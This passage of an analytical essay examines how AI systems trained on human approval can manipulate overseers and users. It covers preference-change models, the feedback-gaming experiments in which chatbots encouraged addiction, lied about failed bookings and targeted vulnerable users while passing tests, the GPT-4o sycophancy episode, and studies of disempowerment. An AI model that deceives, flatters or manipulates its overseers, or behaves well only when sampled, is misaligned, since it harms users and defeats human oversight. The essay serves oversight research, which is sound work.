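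But everyone in the road-sign experiment watched the video before reading the summary, and the summary still swayed many of them. They had watched the video once, a day or two earlier, and couldn't watch it again before answering. Seeing the record first helps the reviewer form her own view, but what she reads next can still change her memory of it.

She could write down what she saw and what she made of it before opening the summary, so that she has a record that stays the same. Writing the note doesn't make her memory more resistant. Chan, Thomas and Bulevich (2009) found in *Recalling a Witnessed Event Increases Eyewitness Suggestibility* that people who took a memory test before hearing misleading information were more likely to repeat the misinformation later. She should therefore consult the note rather than feel surer of her memory because she wrote it down. She should also keep the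 log open while she decides, so that she can look up details such as a server's address instead of relying on memory.

None of this works if the system can change the log or the note. A reviewer who saw a doctored recording first would anchor on the false version and then find that the summary confirmed it. Even an unaltered recording leaves things out. *From Weapons to Events* (2026) points out that police body-camera footage is noisy and shows only the officer's viewpoint, and that publishers often trim it.

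The same work lists what somebody would need to know to contest a claim an AI made about such footage: that the claim was AI-generated, which part of which footage it rests on, which version of the model produced it, and how often the system makes errors in those conditions. If every sentence in a summary linked to a line in the log, a reviewer could check the claim about the backup server in a few seconds and see that it was false.

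Links would have helped much less with the accident summaries, because links only help a reader check what a summary includes, and nineteen of the twenty left out the collision. A reader could have checked every claim in those nineteen against the linked parts of the video without learning that there was a collision. To find omissions, a reviewer has to examine parts of the record that the summary doesn't link to.

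She can't read all of it, since the company uses summaries because a night's log is too long for one person. She could instead read some stretches in full, chosen by a person or at random, before seeing any summary of them. If the system chose the stretches, it could leave out the same things it left out of the summaries. A second reviewer who never sees the summaries could read some of the same stretches, and if the two disagreed, they could go back to the log.

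The experiments don't show how badly a real overseer would do without such precautions. Nothing depended on remembering the road sign correctly, and an overseer who knows that a mistake could let a dangerous system keep running may pay more attention than a paid volunteer watching a cartoon accident. But she may also be tired, and have already read four hundred accurate summaries that month. No system in these studies pursued its own aim; the researchers chose the false details, or told the chatbot to agree or mislead. A system trying to hide something could pick the detail that mattered most and, over a long conversation, find out what she remembered before deciding what to tell her. The studies didn't test this, so an employer can't use their error rates to estimate how often such a system would fool an overseer.

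## Chatbots trained on the approval of people they can influence

A chatbot can learn to influence people without anyone telling it to. Suppose the company that employs the night reviewer has her rate its AI system every morning and trains the system to get higher ratings. The system could raise its ratings by no longer copying files to outside servers, or by getting her to mind the copying less. Training rewards a higher rating the same way in either case.

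Developers commonly train chatbots on people's approval, using *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People, usually paid strangers, compare a chatbot's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce answers that this second model scores highly. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that companies also have reasons to train on users' own feedback, such as a thumbs up, because it is free and satisfied users are good for business.

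*Optimisation in manipulating humans*, an essay on AI control, describes what might happen if an AI meant to satisfy human preferences can also change them. It might turn someone into an *engineered fanatic*, who holds whatever values the AI finds easiest to satisfy, or into a *yes-man*, who agrees to anything it suggests. The essay considers testing for such manipulation by asking whether a small change in the AI's goals would lead it to give people very different values. This would catch an AI that makes fanatics, since each version of the AI would create a different kind, but it would miss one that makes yes-men, because they suit almost any goal. An overseer who had become a yes-man would still appear to be doing the job.

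### A person whose preferences can change

Engineers often describe a system that acts step by step as a *Markov decision process*. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the system can take, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a *reward function* that assigns a score to each step. The goal of training is to find a *policy*, a way of choosing actions, that yields the most total reward. The reward function never changes, so using it to represent what somebody wants means assuming that her preferences never change either.

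Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. Their *Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process*, or DR-MDP, has five parts, $\langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$:

- $S$ is the set of states the outside world can be in.
- $\Theta$ is the set of *cognitive states* the person can be in. A cognitive state, $\theta$, includes anything that affects how she evaluates what happens, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions.
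- $A$ is the set of actions the system can take.
- $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ is the probability that the world and the person will be in particular states at the next step, given their states now and the system's action.
- $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ is the reward that a person in cognitive state $\theta$ would give to a step.

A person in one cognitive state can score any step, including one that happens after her cognitive state has changed. The reviewer who minds copied files can say today what she thinks of copying that will happen after she has stopped minding. Each step therefore has one score for each cognitive state she could be in, and someone has to decide which state's scores to train on. The decision matters only if no single policy is best by every state's scores, a situation Carroll and colleagues call *normatively ambiguous*.

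Carroll and colleagues measure influence against what would have happened to the person if the system had done nothing. A training objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is best by that objective makes the person's cognitive state develop differently than it would have in that case. The definition includes side effects because it doesn't require the system to intend anything. It depends on what counts as "doing nothing", which is awkward for a system whose job is to show people something. In an example about news and clickbait, they treat showing ordinary news as doing nothing, and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary.

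### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He starts in his natural state, in which he would rather never see them, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist. If the system shows them to him, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step and wants to see them always. If it does nothing, he returns to his natural state.

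| Who is judging | System leaves Bob alone | System shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | +10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

(The scores for leaving him alone come from an example in the paper's appendix that Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical.)

One natural way to train the system is to score each step by what Bob thinks at that step. Carroll and colleagues call this *real-time reward*. For a *horizon* of $H$ steps, meaning that the system tries to get the most reward over that many steps, the total is

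$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

If the system always influences Bob, it loses 100 points at the start, while he still objects, and gains 100 at every later step, for a total of $-100 + 100(H-1)$. If it always leaves him alone, it gets $10H$.

| Horizon | Always influence Bob | Always leave him alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | −100 | 10 |
| 2 steps | 0 | 20 |
| 3 steps | 100 | 30 |
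| 10 steps | 800 | 100 |

So with any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keeps him that way. Bob's original objection counts only once, and his approval after he changes soon outweighs it. (A table in the appendix lists the influence as optimal at every horizon, but that doesn't fit these scores or the paper's main text.)

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for a person with two possible cognitive states whom the system can change only once, irreversibly. If she would give a higher average reward per step after the change than the system could get without changing her, the best policy over a long enough horizon is always to change her. The system may lose a lot of reward by making the change, but that loss is limited, while the extra reward keeps accumulating.

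No single planning horizon removes every bad incentive. Training systems to look only a step or two ahead removes some, because some kinds of influence take many steps and others don't produce a reward soon enough. But clickbait gets a click now and makes people distrust the recommendations later, so a system that looks one step ahead always chooses it, whereas one with a longer horizon can learn to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues mention that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

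Another option is to score every step by Bob's initial values, replacing $\theta_t$ in the formula with $\theta_0$. Ten steps of influence now score −1,000 and ten steps of leaving him alone score 100, so the system leaves him alone. This seems much better, but the result depends on when somebody asked Bob what he wanted. If he was already a conspiracy theorist at that point, the system would go on showing him conspiracy theories, and if he recovered his old views it would change him back. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Asking Bob again every year might not help, since he would probably ask for more conspiracy theories.

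A system that judges outcomes by a person's initial values can even end up changing those values. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet. His AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then come to hate it. A system that scores everything by Derek's original ambition would push him into poetry and keep encouraging him to write, even though the Derek living that life would score every step at −10.

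### Eight choices of whose judgement counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, each of which chooses differently among a person's possible judgements.

| Notion | How it scores the system | What happens to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step by the person's cognitive state at that step | Becomes a conspiracy theorist if the horizon is three steps or more |
| Final reward | Every step by the person's last cognitive state | Becomes a conspiracy theorist, even with a horizon of one step |
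| Initial reward | Every step by the person's first cognitive state | Left alone, unless he starts as a conspiracy theorist |
| Natural shifts reward | Each step by the cognitive states the person would have had without the system | Left alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | As real-time reward, but allowing only policies that don't alter how the person develops | Left alone |
| Myopic reward | Only the present step, by the person's present cognitive state | Left alone, unless he is already a conspiracy theorist |
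| Privileged reward | Every step by one cognitive state that somebody has picked as the right one | Depends on which Bob they pick |
| ParetoUD | Allows only policies that every cognitive state rates at least as highly as doing nothing, then picks one that can't be improved for one state without making it worse for another | Left alone |

Final reward gives the system the most freedom to change people. With a horizon of one step, influencing Bob scores +100, because he is already a conspiracy theorist by the time he judges it, while leaving him alone scores only +10. This makes ratification the training target, and it has the same flaw here as in the memory edit.

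Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary RLHF to final reward, since raters judge an answer after reading it, when its flattery or air of authority has already affected them. They compare recommender systems trained on clicks to real-time reward. The comparisons are loose and depend on simplifying assumptions. Reading one answer rarely changes a rater the way conspiracy theories change Bob, and the paper also lists RLHF under myopic reward.

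Natural shifts reward works well for Bob but badly in other cases. Derek would have kept wanting to be a poet if the system had done nothing, so the system still pushes him into poetry. It also still serves clickbait, and it doesn't try to help people become wiser than they would have been anyway. Myopic reward has the same problems with Derek and clickbait, and it makes systems less capable. Privileged reward works well if whoever chooses the cognitive state chooses well, but that choice was the original problem. Six of the eight objectives can permit influence that people would have good reason to object to.

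The other two, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD, block nearly all change. Constrained real-time reward does nothing in all five of the paper's examples, and ParetoUD does nothing in four of them. It leaves Bob alone because the original Bob rates every other policy lower. It acts only in the case of Charlie, who drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two, and always falls one short of his target. The system makes him anxious enough about dehydration that he aims for three and drinks two. Carroll and colleagues mark this result as hard to assess. Teachers and therapists often influence people despite their initial objections, and a system that needed the approval of every possible version of a pupil could teach very little.

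ParetoUD has the most demanding consent requirement of the eight notions. A system could change the night reviewer only if her current self, her changed self, and every other version of her that it could bring about all preferred the resulting policy to inaction. This is much stronger than requiring advance consent or ratification alone. But all eight notions consider only the person the system might change, not the people who rely on her. If every version of the reviewer would be happier not worrying about copied files, ParetoUD could allow a system to remove that worry, and the company would lose the check she provides.

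### Why the numbers can't decide

Carroll and colleagues argue that it may be impossible for any formula to give the right answer every time. They use the appendix example that supplied Bob's missing scores. In it, Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once she is energised, she scores a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100.

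These are Bob's numbers exactly, and the actions change Diana in the same way that they change Bob. Yet many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and would not want the other system to convert Bob. A formula that uses only the states, actions, transitions and rewards has to treat the two cases alike, so it will get at least one of them wrong for anyone with those intuitions. (Someone might reasonably think the trainer should respect Diana's wish to stay on the couch, in which case a formula could satisfy them about both. But it would be easy to find another pair.)

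The description leaves out differences between the cases, such as that conspiracy theories tend to be false and exercise tends to be good for people. Carroll and colleagues accept that it is incomplete, but they doubt that anyone could include everything relevant for a system that talks to millions of people about everything from hobbies to politics. Anyone who did would be adding a judgement about which changes are good. The mathematics doesn't supply that judgement, because the scores record only how strongly each version of Bob approves, not whether he has good reasons.

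The problem might also lie in the scores. If Bob really dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, perhaps he should score the first act of influence at −10,000, so that the later points can't outweigh it over any ordinary period. But the later Bob could raise his scores too, and each would keep trying to outscore the other. Adding up their scores also assumes that a point means the same to both men, which philosophers and economists dispute. That is a good reason to doubt that 800 points represent anything good for Bob, but it wouldn't protect him, because a system trained on real-time reward would add up the points anyway.

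Making the person's cognitive state part of the state of the world doesn't avoid the problem either. The designer would then have a single reward function, but would still have to decide whether it scores each step by the person's current view or by some other view. Carroll and colleagues prove that once somebody has chosen how to score a whole sequence of events, the problem can always be rewritten as an ordinary Markov decision process.

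Carroll and colleagues remain "cautiously optimistic" because people already help friends and children whose preferences are changing, mostly in ways that everyone finds acceptable, without a theory of which preferences count. This is a fair point, but unlike most friends, these chatbots are trained on scores for users' expressions of gratitude, and they help millions of people rather than a few.

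### Training a chatbot on simulated users

In November 2024, Williams and colleagues published an experiment on what a chatbot learns when its developer trains it directly on users' feedback. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training and behaved well in almost all of their tests. The users were simulated. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 128,000 situations to begin the conversations. A separate copy of Llama, or GPT-4o-mini in one setting, played the user and rated the chatbot's messages from 1 to 10.

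The researchers trained the chatbot with repeated rounds of *Kahneman-Tversky Optimization*, which can learn from separate good and bad examples without people comparing two answers to the same question. In each round, the chatbot held a batch of conversations, without being instructed to manipulate anyone. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth as having a thumbs up from users and the lowest-rated sixteenth as having a thumbs down. They then adjusted the chatbot to produce more messages like those in the first group and fewer like those in the second, and used the new version for the next round.

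The experiment had four settings, and the chatbot learned harmful behaviour in all of them within a few rounds.

In the therapy setting, users described a habit such as drinking, gambling or theft, and gave high ratings when the chatbot supported it, so the chatbot learned to encourage these habits. One user was a pharmacist with a gambling addiction who was thinking of selling medicine from her pharmacy to pay for lottery tickets. The trained chatbot called her plan clever and advised her on how to keep anyone from noticing.

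In the booking setting, users asked for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event ticket, and the booking tool always failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give low ratings when the chatbot mentioned it, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it tried to talk users out of the trip or kept asking for details as though the booking hadn't failed.

Users in the advice setting were unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking or online gambling. If they tried it, the simulation gave them a good experience, which could raise their ratings of the rest of the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and users became much more likely to go ahead. In the political setting, it learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user's question implied, however extreme.

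Williams and colleagues repeated the training with three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 models and again saw large increases in harmful behaviour, so the result wasn't limited to one small model.

These results are weaker evidence about preference change than the Bob example might suggest. Williams and colleagues observed what they call *feedback gaming*, in which the chatbot exploited flaws in how users already gave feedback. They distinguish it from *tampering*, which would change users more deeply and lastingly, for example by altering their values. The pharmacist already wanted someone to approve of her plan. The advice setting comes closest to changing what people want, but even there the chatbot changed only a decision within a single conversation.

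The training conversations were also very short, with only one or two chatbot turns, because training on up to ten was unstable and didn't significantly increase harm. By the calculation in the Bob example, a system that looks so few steps ahead gains nothing by converting anyone. The chatbot found ways to get approval immediately, so its behaviour was more like clickbait than slow conversion. A better training method might also produce slower forms of influence, but this experiment didn't show that.

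### Two users in a hundred

Many real people who ask for help with an addiction would give a low rating to a chatbot that encouraged it. So Williams and colleagues divided the therapy users into two groups. One group rewarded harmful encouragement, as before, and the other rewarded good advice. The chatbot could read background information about each user, which suggested whether she was gullible and dependent on the chatbot or able to make her own decisions.

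Even when only 2 percent of users rewarded harmful answers, the chatbot learned to give harmful answers to those users and appropriate ones to everyone else. It responded quite differently to nearly identical requests from two users with different characters. Giving each group the answers it rewards gets the chatbot the highest ratings.

Describing users as gullible may have made the vulnerable ones too easy to identify. The researchers also tested subtler clues, with half the users vulnerable. In one test, the two groups differed only in their favourite colour, and the chatbot learned to target people who liked red. In another, both groups began with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only from what they said next. It then behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with vulnerable users and 20 percent of those with the others. The researchers didn't try these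 subtler clues when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, so it is less certain that a chatbot could use them to find a few vulnerable people.

This matters for oversight because people usually test a chatbot by sampling its behavior across many users. When 2 percent of the therapy users were vulnerable, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Similarly, if a system had learned from years of ratings that the regular night reviewer was easy to reassure, an inspector who took over her desk for one night might see it behave perfectly.

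### Safety training and filters

Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into each round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when they made up as much as 75 percent of the training data, but it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. A developer who looked only at those scores would think the problem had got better.

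They also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before the chatbot learned from them. They tried four versions: a general instruction to look for harm, a longer set of principles, a five-point harmfulness scale, and one that used the harmful conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly the best.

In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from learning to lie about bookings, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from making one, for instance by asking whether they were sure about travelling in that weather. A customer falsely told that she has a ticket will eventually find out, but one who was persuaded to stay at home may never suspect anything and may think the decision was her own.

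The filters failed for different reasons in different settings. In the therapy and political settings, they caught most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot learned from the borderline ones that remained and still produced plainly harmful answers. In the booking and advice settings, they often did not flag the subtler behaviour as harmful.

Williams and colleagues also let a chatbot from the therapy experiment write out its reasoning before answering. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and it quite often expressed a willingness to deceive people for their own good. The researchers call this *RL-induced motivated reasoning* (RL is reinforcement learning) and compare it to the way people find reasons for what they already want to do. They warn that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. Whether or not it does, an overseer who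 read it might be reassured by the kind explanation it gives for bad advice.

It is unclear how far these results apply to real users. Williams and colleagues admit that parts of the simulation were unrealistic, including a booking tool that always failed and risky choices that made people happy. They aimed to show that the behaviour could emerge, and given the 2 percent result, their argument requires only a few real people to give feedback of this kind. That is plausible, but the evidence is still early and comes from small models and simulated people, with most of the grading done by another model.

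There was some evidence from real people at the time. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and others in which training on human feedback led models to mislead evaluators about factual and coding questions. They also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback, but so few cases can't show that the training caused the chatbots' behavior.

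### Is approval really to blame?

Williams and colleagues thought it somewhat unclear how much sycophancy came from reinforcement learning and how much was already in the text that models first learn from. Later studies have reached different conclusions.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically that training on preferences makes a model more sycophantic when sycophantic answers are more common among its high-scoring answers than among all its answers. Suppose a chatbot agrees with a mistaken user in 30 answers out of 100, but in 15 of the 20 best-scoring ones. Training it towards the best-scoring answers will make it agree more often. If only 3 of those 20 agreed, the same training would make it agree less often.

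So the effect depends on what raters reward. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an analysis of preference data from the AI company Anthropic. In that data, matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Both people and the models trained to predict their choices sometimes ranked a convincingly written sycophantic answer above a correct one.

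But Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, found that most sycophancy was present before preference training began. They studied three small models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. Such models first learn to predict text, then learn from example answers to instructions, and then from preferences. Yang and colleagues tested whether each copy abandoned correct answers when a user objected, echoed users' opinions, and flattered people who asked for personal advice.

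Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine comparisons (three models on three tests), by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In all nine, the model's score before preference training was already at least 92 percent of its score afterward. On the personal advice test, for example, OLMo 3's score rose from 52.9 to 83.9 percent while it learned from example answers, and then only to 87.9 percent while it learned from preferences.

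OLMo 3's tendency to echo opinions rose by about two points during preference training and then, oddly, by almost twelve points in a later stage meant to reward answers that can be checked. Evidently, things other than approval can also make a model more agreeable.

*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that models trained to sound warmer were about 8 percentage points more likely to give a wrong answer, and about 11 points more likely when the user had stated a belief.

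Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choices of training data may be more responsible for sycophancy than users' preferences are. This seems a fair correction to the common view that chatbots flatter people because people asked for it, but it doesn't refute the argument about Bob. The preference training they studied used stored comparisons between answers, so the models couldn't learn what worked on a particular rater, whereas a system trained for a year on one reviewer's ratings could. The example answers might also pass on the effects of approval if other chatbots trained on approval had written them.

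If Yang and colleagues are right, a chatbot may flatter its overseer even without preference training, so leaving that training out won't make it safe to put in front of her. If Carroll and colleagues are right, training it on her ratings could still make it worse, in ways tailored to her. The company should therefore avoid using her ratings as a reward, and have people who never talk to the system judge its work from an independent record. That would cost more than collecting her ratings, and the company still wouldn't know whether the system had already changed the overseer.

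A user who presses thumbs up has approved of one answer, which isn't consent to much. She probably doesn't know that the system may learn from her approval how to get more of it.

These later studies measure how chatbots behave rather than how people change. The best-known case of such training affecting many real users is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which the company withdrew within days because it was too sycophantic.

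## The withdrawal of GPT-4o and the users who opposed it

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT from May 2024 to August 2025, and many people grew attached to it. When OpenAI removed it, users protested so strongly that the company brought it back for paying customers within days and kept it for another six months. Few of these users had a formal role in overseeing the model, but their attachment put pressure on the people who had to decide what happened to it.

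### An update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI combined several changes to GPT-4o into one update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that one change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably increased the sycophancy because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The updated model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

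Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard tests, which looked good but did not track sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. The company released it because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

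OpenAI had therefore used people's approval both to train the model and to check whether the training had worked. The check was weak because the update flattered the people trying it. The expert testers talked to the same model, but their job was to compare it with OpenAI's written standards, and they came closer to noticing the problem.

### Removal, return and retirement

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The programmer Willison (2025) pointed out that OpenAI gave no notice period. Users lost the older models as soon as their accounts received GPT-5, and their existing GPT-4o chats opened in the new model. Wu (2026) reports in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration.

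Users began protesting within hours, many under the hashtag #keep4o. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* describes customers who said they had cancelled their subscriptions in protest. On 8 August OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring the model back for ChatGPT Plus subscribers. By 12 August all paying users could select it, and VentureBeat reported that Altman had promised to give "plenty of notice" before removing it again.

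Users who chose GPT-4o could still get answers from another model. In late September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever one the user had chosen. Someone who paid for GPT-4o because it comforted her could therefore lose it when she was most upset.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. That figure probably understates the demand. OpenAI had restored the model only for paying customers, so if the 0.1 percent is a share of all users, the total includes many who couldn't have chosen GPT-4o. Even 0.1 percent would be half a million people, based on the 500 million weekly users OpenAI had reported the previous spring.

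Small (2026) reports in *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* that more than 21,000 people signed a petition to save GPT-4o, and that OpenAI faced several wrongful-death lawsuits mentioning the model. This time the company didn't reverse its decision to withdraw it. OpenAI says that business and education customers could use GPT-4o inside customised chatbots until 3 April, when it removed the model from ChatGPT entirely.

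### What the protesters wanted

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts that carried the hashtag on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27 percent expressed an emotional attachment to GPT-4o, 13 percent described depending on it for work or other practical purposes, and some did both. One person had used it as a "partner" in a creative business and called its sudden removal a huge blow. Another had a companion called Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

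Many people also resented having no say. In 31 posts, users described the change with words such as "forced" or "imposed". About half of those posts also mentioned rights or fair treatment, compared with about 15 percent of the others, but they were no more likely to express grief. Thirty-one posts is a very small sample, but the difference suggests that some of the anger was about how OpenAI removed the model and could have been avoided.

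Wu collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Of those that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 percent mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31 percent its style or the quality of its answers, 29 percent users' rights, and 28 percent the lack of an equivalent replacement. (A post could count under two of these.)

In 42 percent of the posts containing a demand, users asked OpenAI to keep or restore access. In 21 percent, they asked it to stop or reverse interventions in the model's behaviour, including the switching between models and the safety restrictions. The second demand matters more for oversight because these users were opposing controls on a system that was still running. Some of their complaints may have been justified, since OpenAI acknowledged that its models could be "overly cautious or preachy".

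Neither collection shows what ChatGPT's users as a whole thought. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts. Wu's came from 6,270, which posted about ten times each on average. People who were content with GPT-5 had little reason to use the hashtag. Wu also used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, to sort the posts into categories. The only reliability checks so far cover the reasons people gave, not their demands.

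### A product of the system, or an informed judgement?

On a sceptical reading, GPT-4o itself produced the attachment, so the attachment is weak evidence of whether the chatbot was good for anyone. OpenAI trains its models partly on users' approval, which rewards a chatbot for influencing people as well as for helping them. Lonely or distressed users may be especially likely to value a chatbot that always sounds pleased to hear from them, and especially unlikely to notice the harm it does them. Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o* quotes a user who called AI "the only one without bias, without prejudice, with no personal agenda", but a chatbot trained on approval is rewarded for pleasing people.

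But the April update doesn't prove this reading. OpenAI withdrew that version within days, so it wasn't the one people were defending in August. Users may even have helped get it withdrawn, since OpenAI says it was monitoring their feedback, among other signals, when it realised something was wrong.

The opposing view is that these users were adults who had used GPT-4o for months, compared it with its replacement, and found the replacement worse for them. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit user who said GPT-4o had helped with anxiety, depression and "some of the darkest periods of my life". A psychologist told Fortune (2026) that some users, particularly those who are socially ostracised or neurodivergent, could benefit from practising social skills with a friendly chatbot. If GPT-4o did help its users, their attachment to it was no more suspicious than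 people's attachment to good doctors and teachers.

Other people could check some of the protesters' reasons. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a comparison of Japanese and English reactions, includes a user's complaint that the new version struggled with reasoning and sometimes contradicted itself. However, the first comparisons were unfair to GPT-5. In a post that Willison reproduces, Altman said that the software choosing between versions of GPT-5 had broken on launch day, which made it seem "way dumber". The fault can't explain why people were still objecting six months later.

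Each reading probably fits some of these users. The owner of the creative business could tell whether the work had got worse, and OpenAI had good reason to believe that complaint. Someone who felt unable to get through the day without GPT-4o might be right that it kept her going, or it might have made her less able to manage without it, and she would plead for it just as hard in either case.

### What Anthropic found in conversations with Claude

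Anthropic, which makes the rival chatbot Claude, has studied whether people approve of conversations that may be bad for them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. It defines a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values.

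A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so the researchers mainly measured *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation would have one of these effects, and rated it from none to severe. They looked separately for signs that an effect had occurred, such as someone acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had written for them.

| What the conversation might distort | Example of severe potential | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs that it happened |
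|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to Claude | Lower, but at least 0.01% | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | Lower, but at least 0.01% | 0.018% |

(The last column also includes conversations in which the potential was only moderate.)

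These percentages are small, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 that carried a severe risk of distorting someone's beliefs. Personal subjects were the riskiest. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software.

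Claude most often put people's beliefs at risk by validating what they already thought. In some severe cases, it told users that ordinary technical glitches proved somebody was spying on them. Among conversations with at least moderate potential for harm, signs of actual harm were more common when the user was strongly attached to Claude or treated it as an authority. This is only a correlation, and people in trouble may be more likely both to become attached and to come to harm.

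To find out how users felt about such conversations, the researchers examined a separate set of more than 500,000 that people had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, whether the potential concerned beliefs, value judgements or actions. Users who showed signs of adopting false beliefs also gave better ratings than average, but those who seemed to have acted against their own values gave much worse ones.

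The method partly produces that last contrast, because the researchers often identified such actions by the user's regret. The result about beliefs is more useful. A person who has come to believe something false doesn't usually feel misled, so her approval doesn't help anyone detect the problem.

Training doesn't necessarily make Claude more likely to give disempowering answers. Sharma and colleagues also tested a *preference model*, which scores answers during training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to tempt Claude into disempowering answers, then used the preference model to choose the best of up to 32 attempts at each. This didn't change the share of disempowering answers much. The preference model was a better guide than users' ratings suggested, but it didn't protect people from disempowering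 answers.

Anthropic was studying its own product and used its own models for most of the classifying. It has an obvious interest in finding low rates, but it published unflattering results and the prompts others need to repeat the work, and two of the four authors work elsewhere. More than 95 percent of the main classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because it counts as agreement a case that a human rated moderate and the classifier rated severe.

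Even a very accurate classifier can give a misleading rate for something this rare. If it wrongly labeled one in every 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those errors would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076 percent. Some real cases could also be missing, because an earlier screening step discarded slightly more than a tenth of the relevant conversations. The figures are best treated as rough estimates for Claude in one week of December, and they don't measure how many of GPT-4o's defenders had been misled. They do make it harder to treat users' approval as proof that a chatbot is helping them.

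### What would separate the two readings

The best evidence would come from a trial that randomly assigned people either a warm, agreeable chatbot or a plainer one. After several months, researchers would measure how everyone was doing and ask who wanted to keep their chatbot. If the people with the warm one were no better off but much more determined to keep it, that would support the sceptical reading. If the people who most wanted to keep it were mainly those whose lives had improved, their attachment would look more like good judgement.

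Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained conversation with AI, neither of which found clear long-term benefits for mental or social wellbeing. This counts somewhat against the protesters. But participants in a trial may be quite unlike people who sought out GPT-4o, and the average effect could be near zero even if some people benefited a lot and others were harmed.

A cheaper test would be a blind comparison, in which former users talk to GPT-4o and a newer model without knowing which is which. People who had wanted GPT-4o for the quality of its answers should still prefer it. If users couldn't tell the models apart, the name and the shared history probably mattered more to them than the model, and a successor that kept the history might suit them just as well.

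Researchers could also ask the protesters again now that they have lived without GPT-4o for months, much as doctors can ask a patient about his brain stimulator while it is off. Researchers wouldn't learn much if the protesters only missed it less, since people get used to losing good friends too. They would learn more if many said they were sleeping better and seeing more of their families, or that they had been coping with GPT-4o's help and no longer were. Researchers would have to count anyone who had moved to another flattering chatbot separately.

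### How far OpenAI gave way

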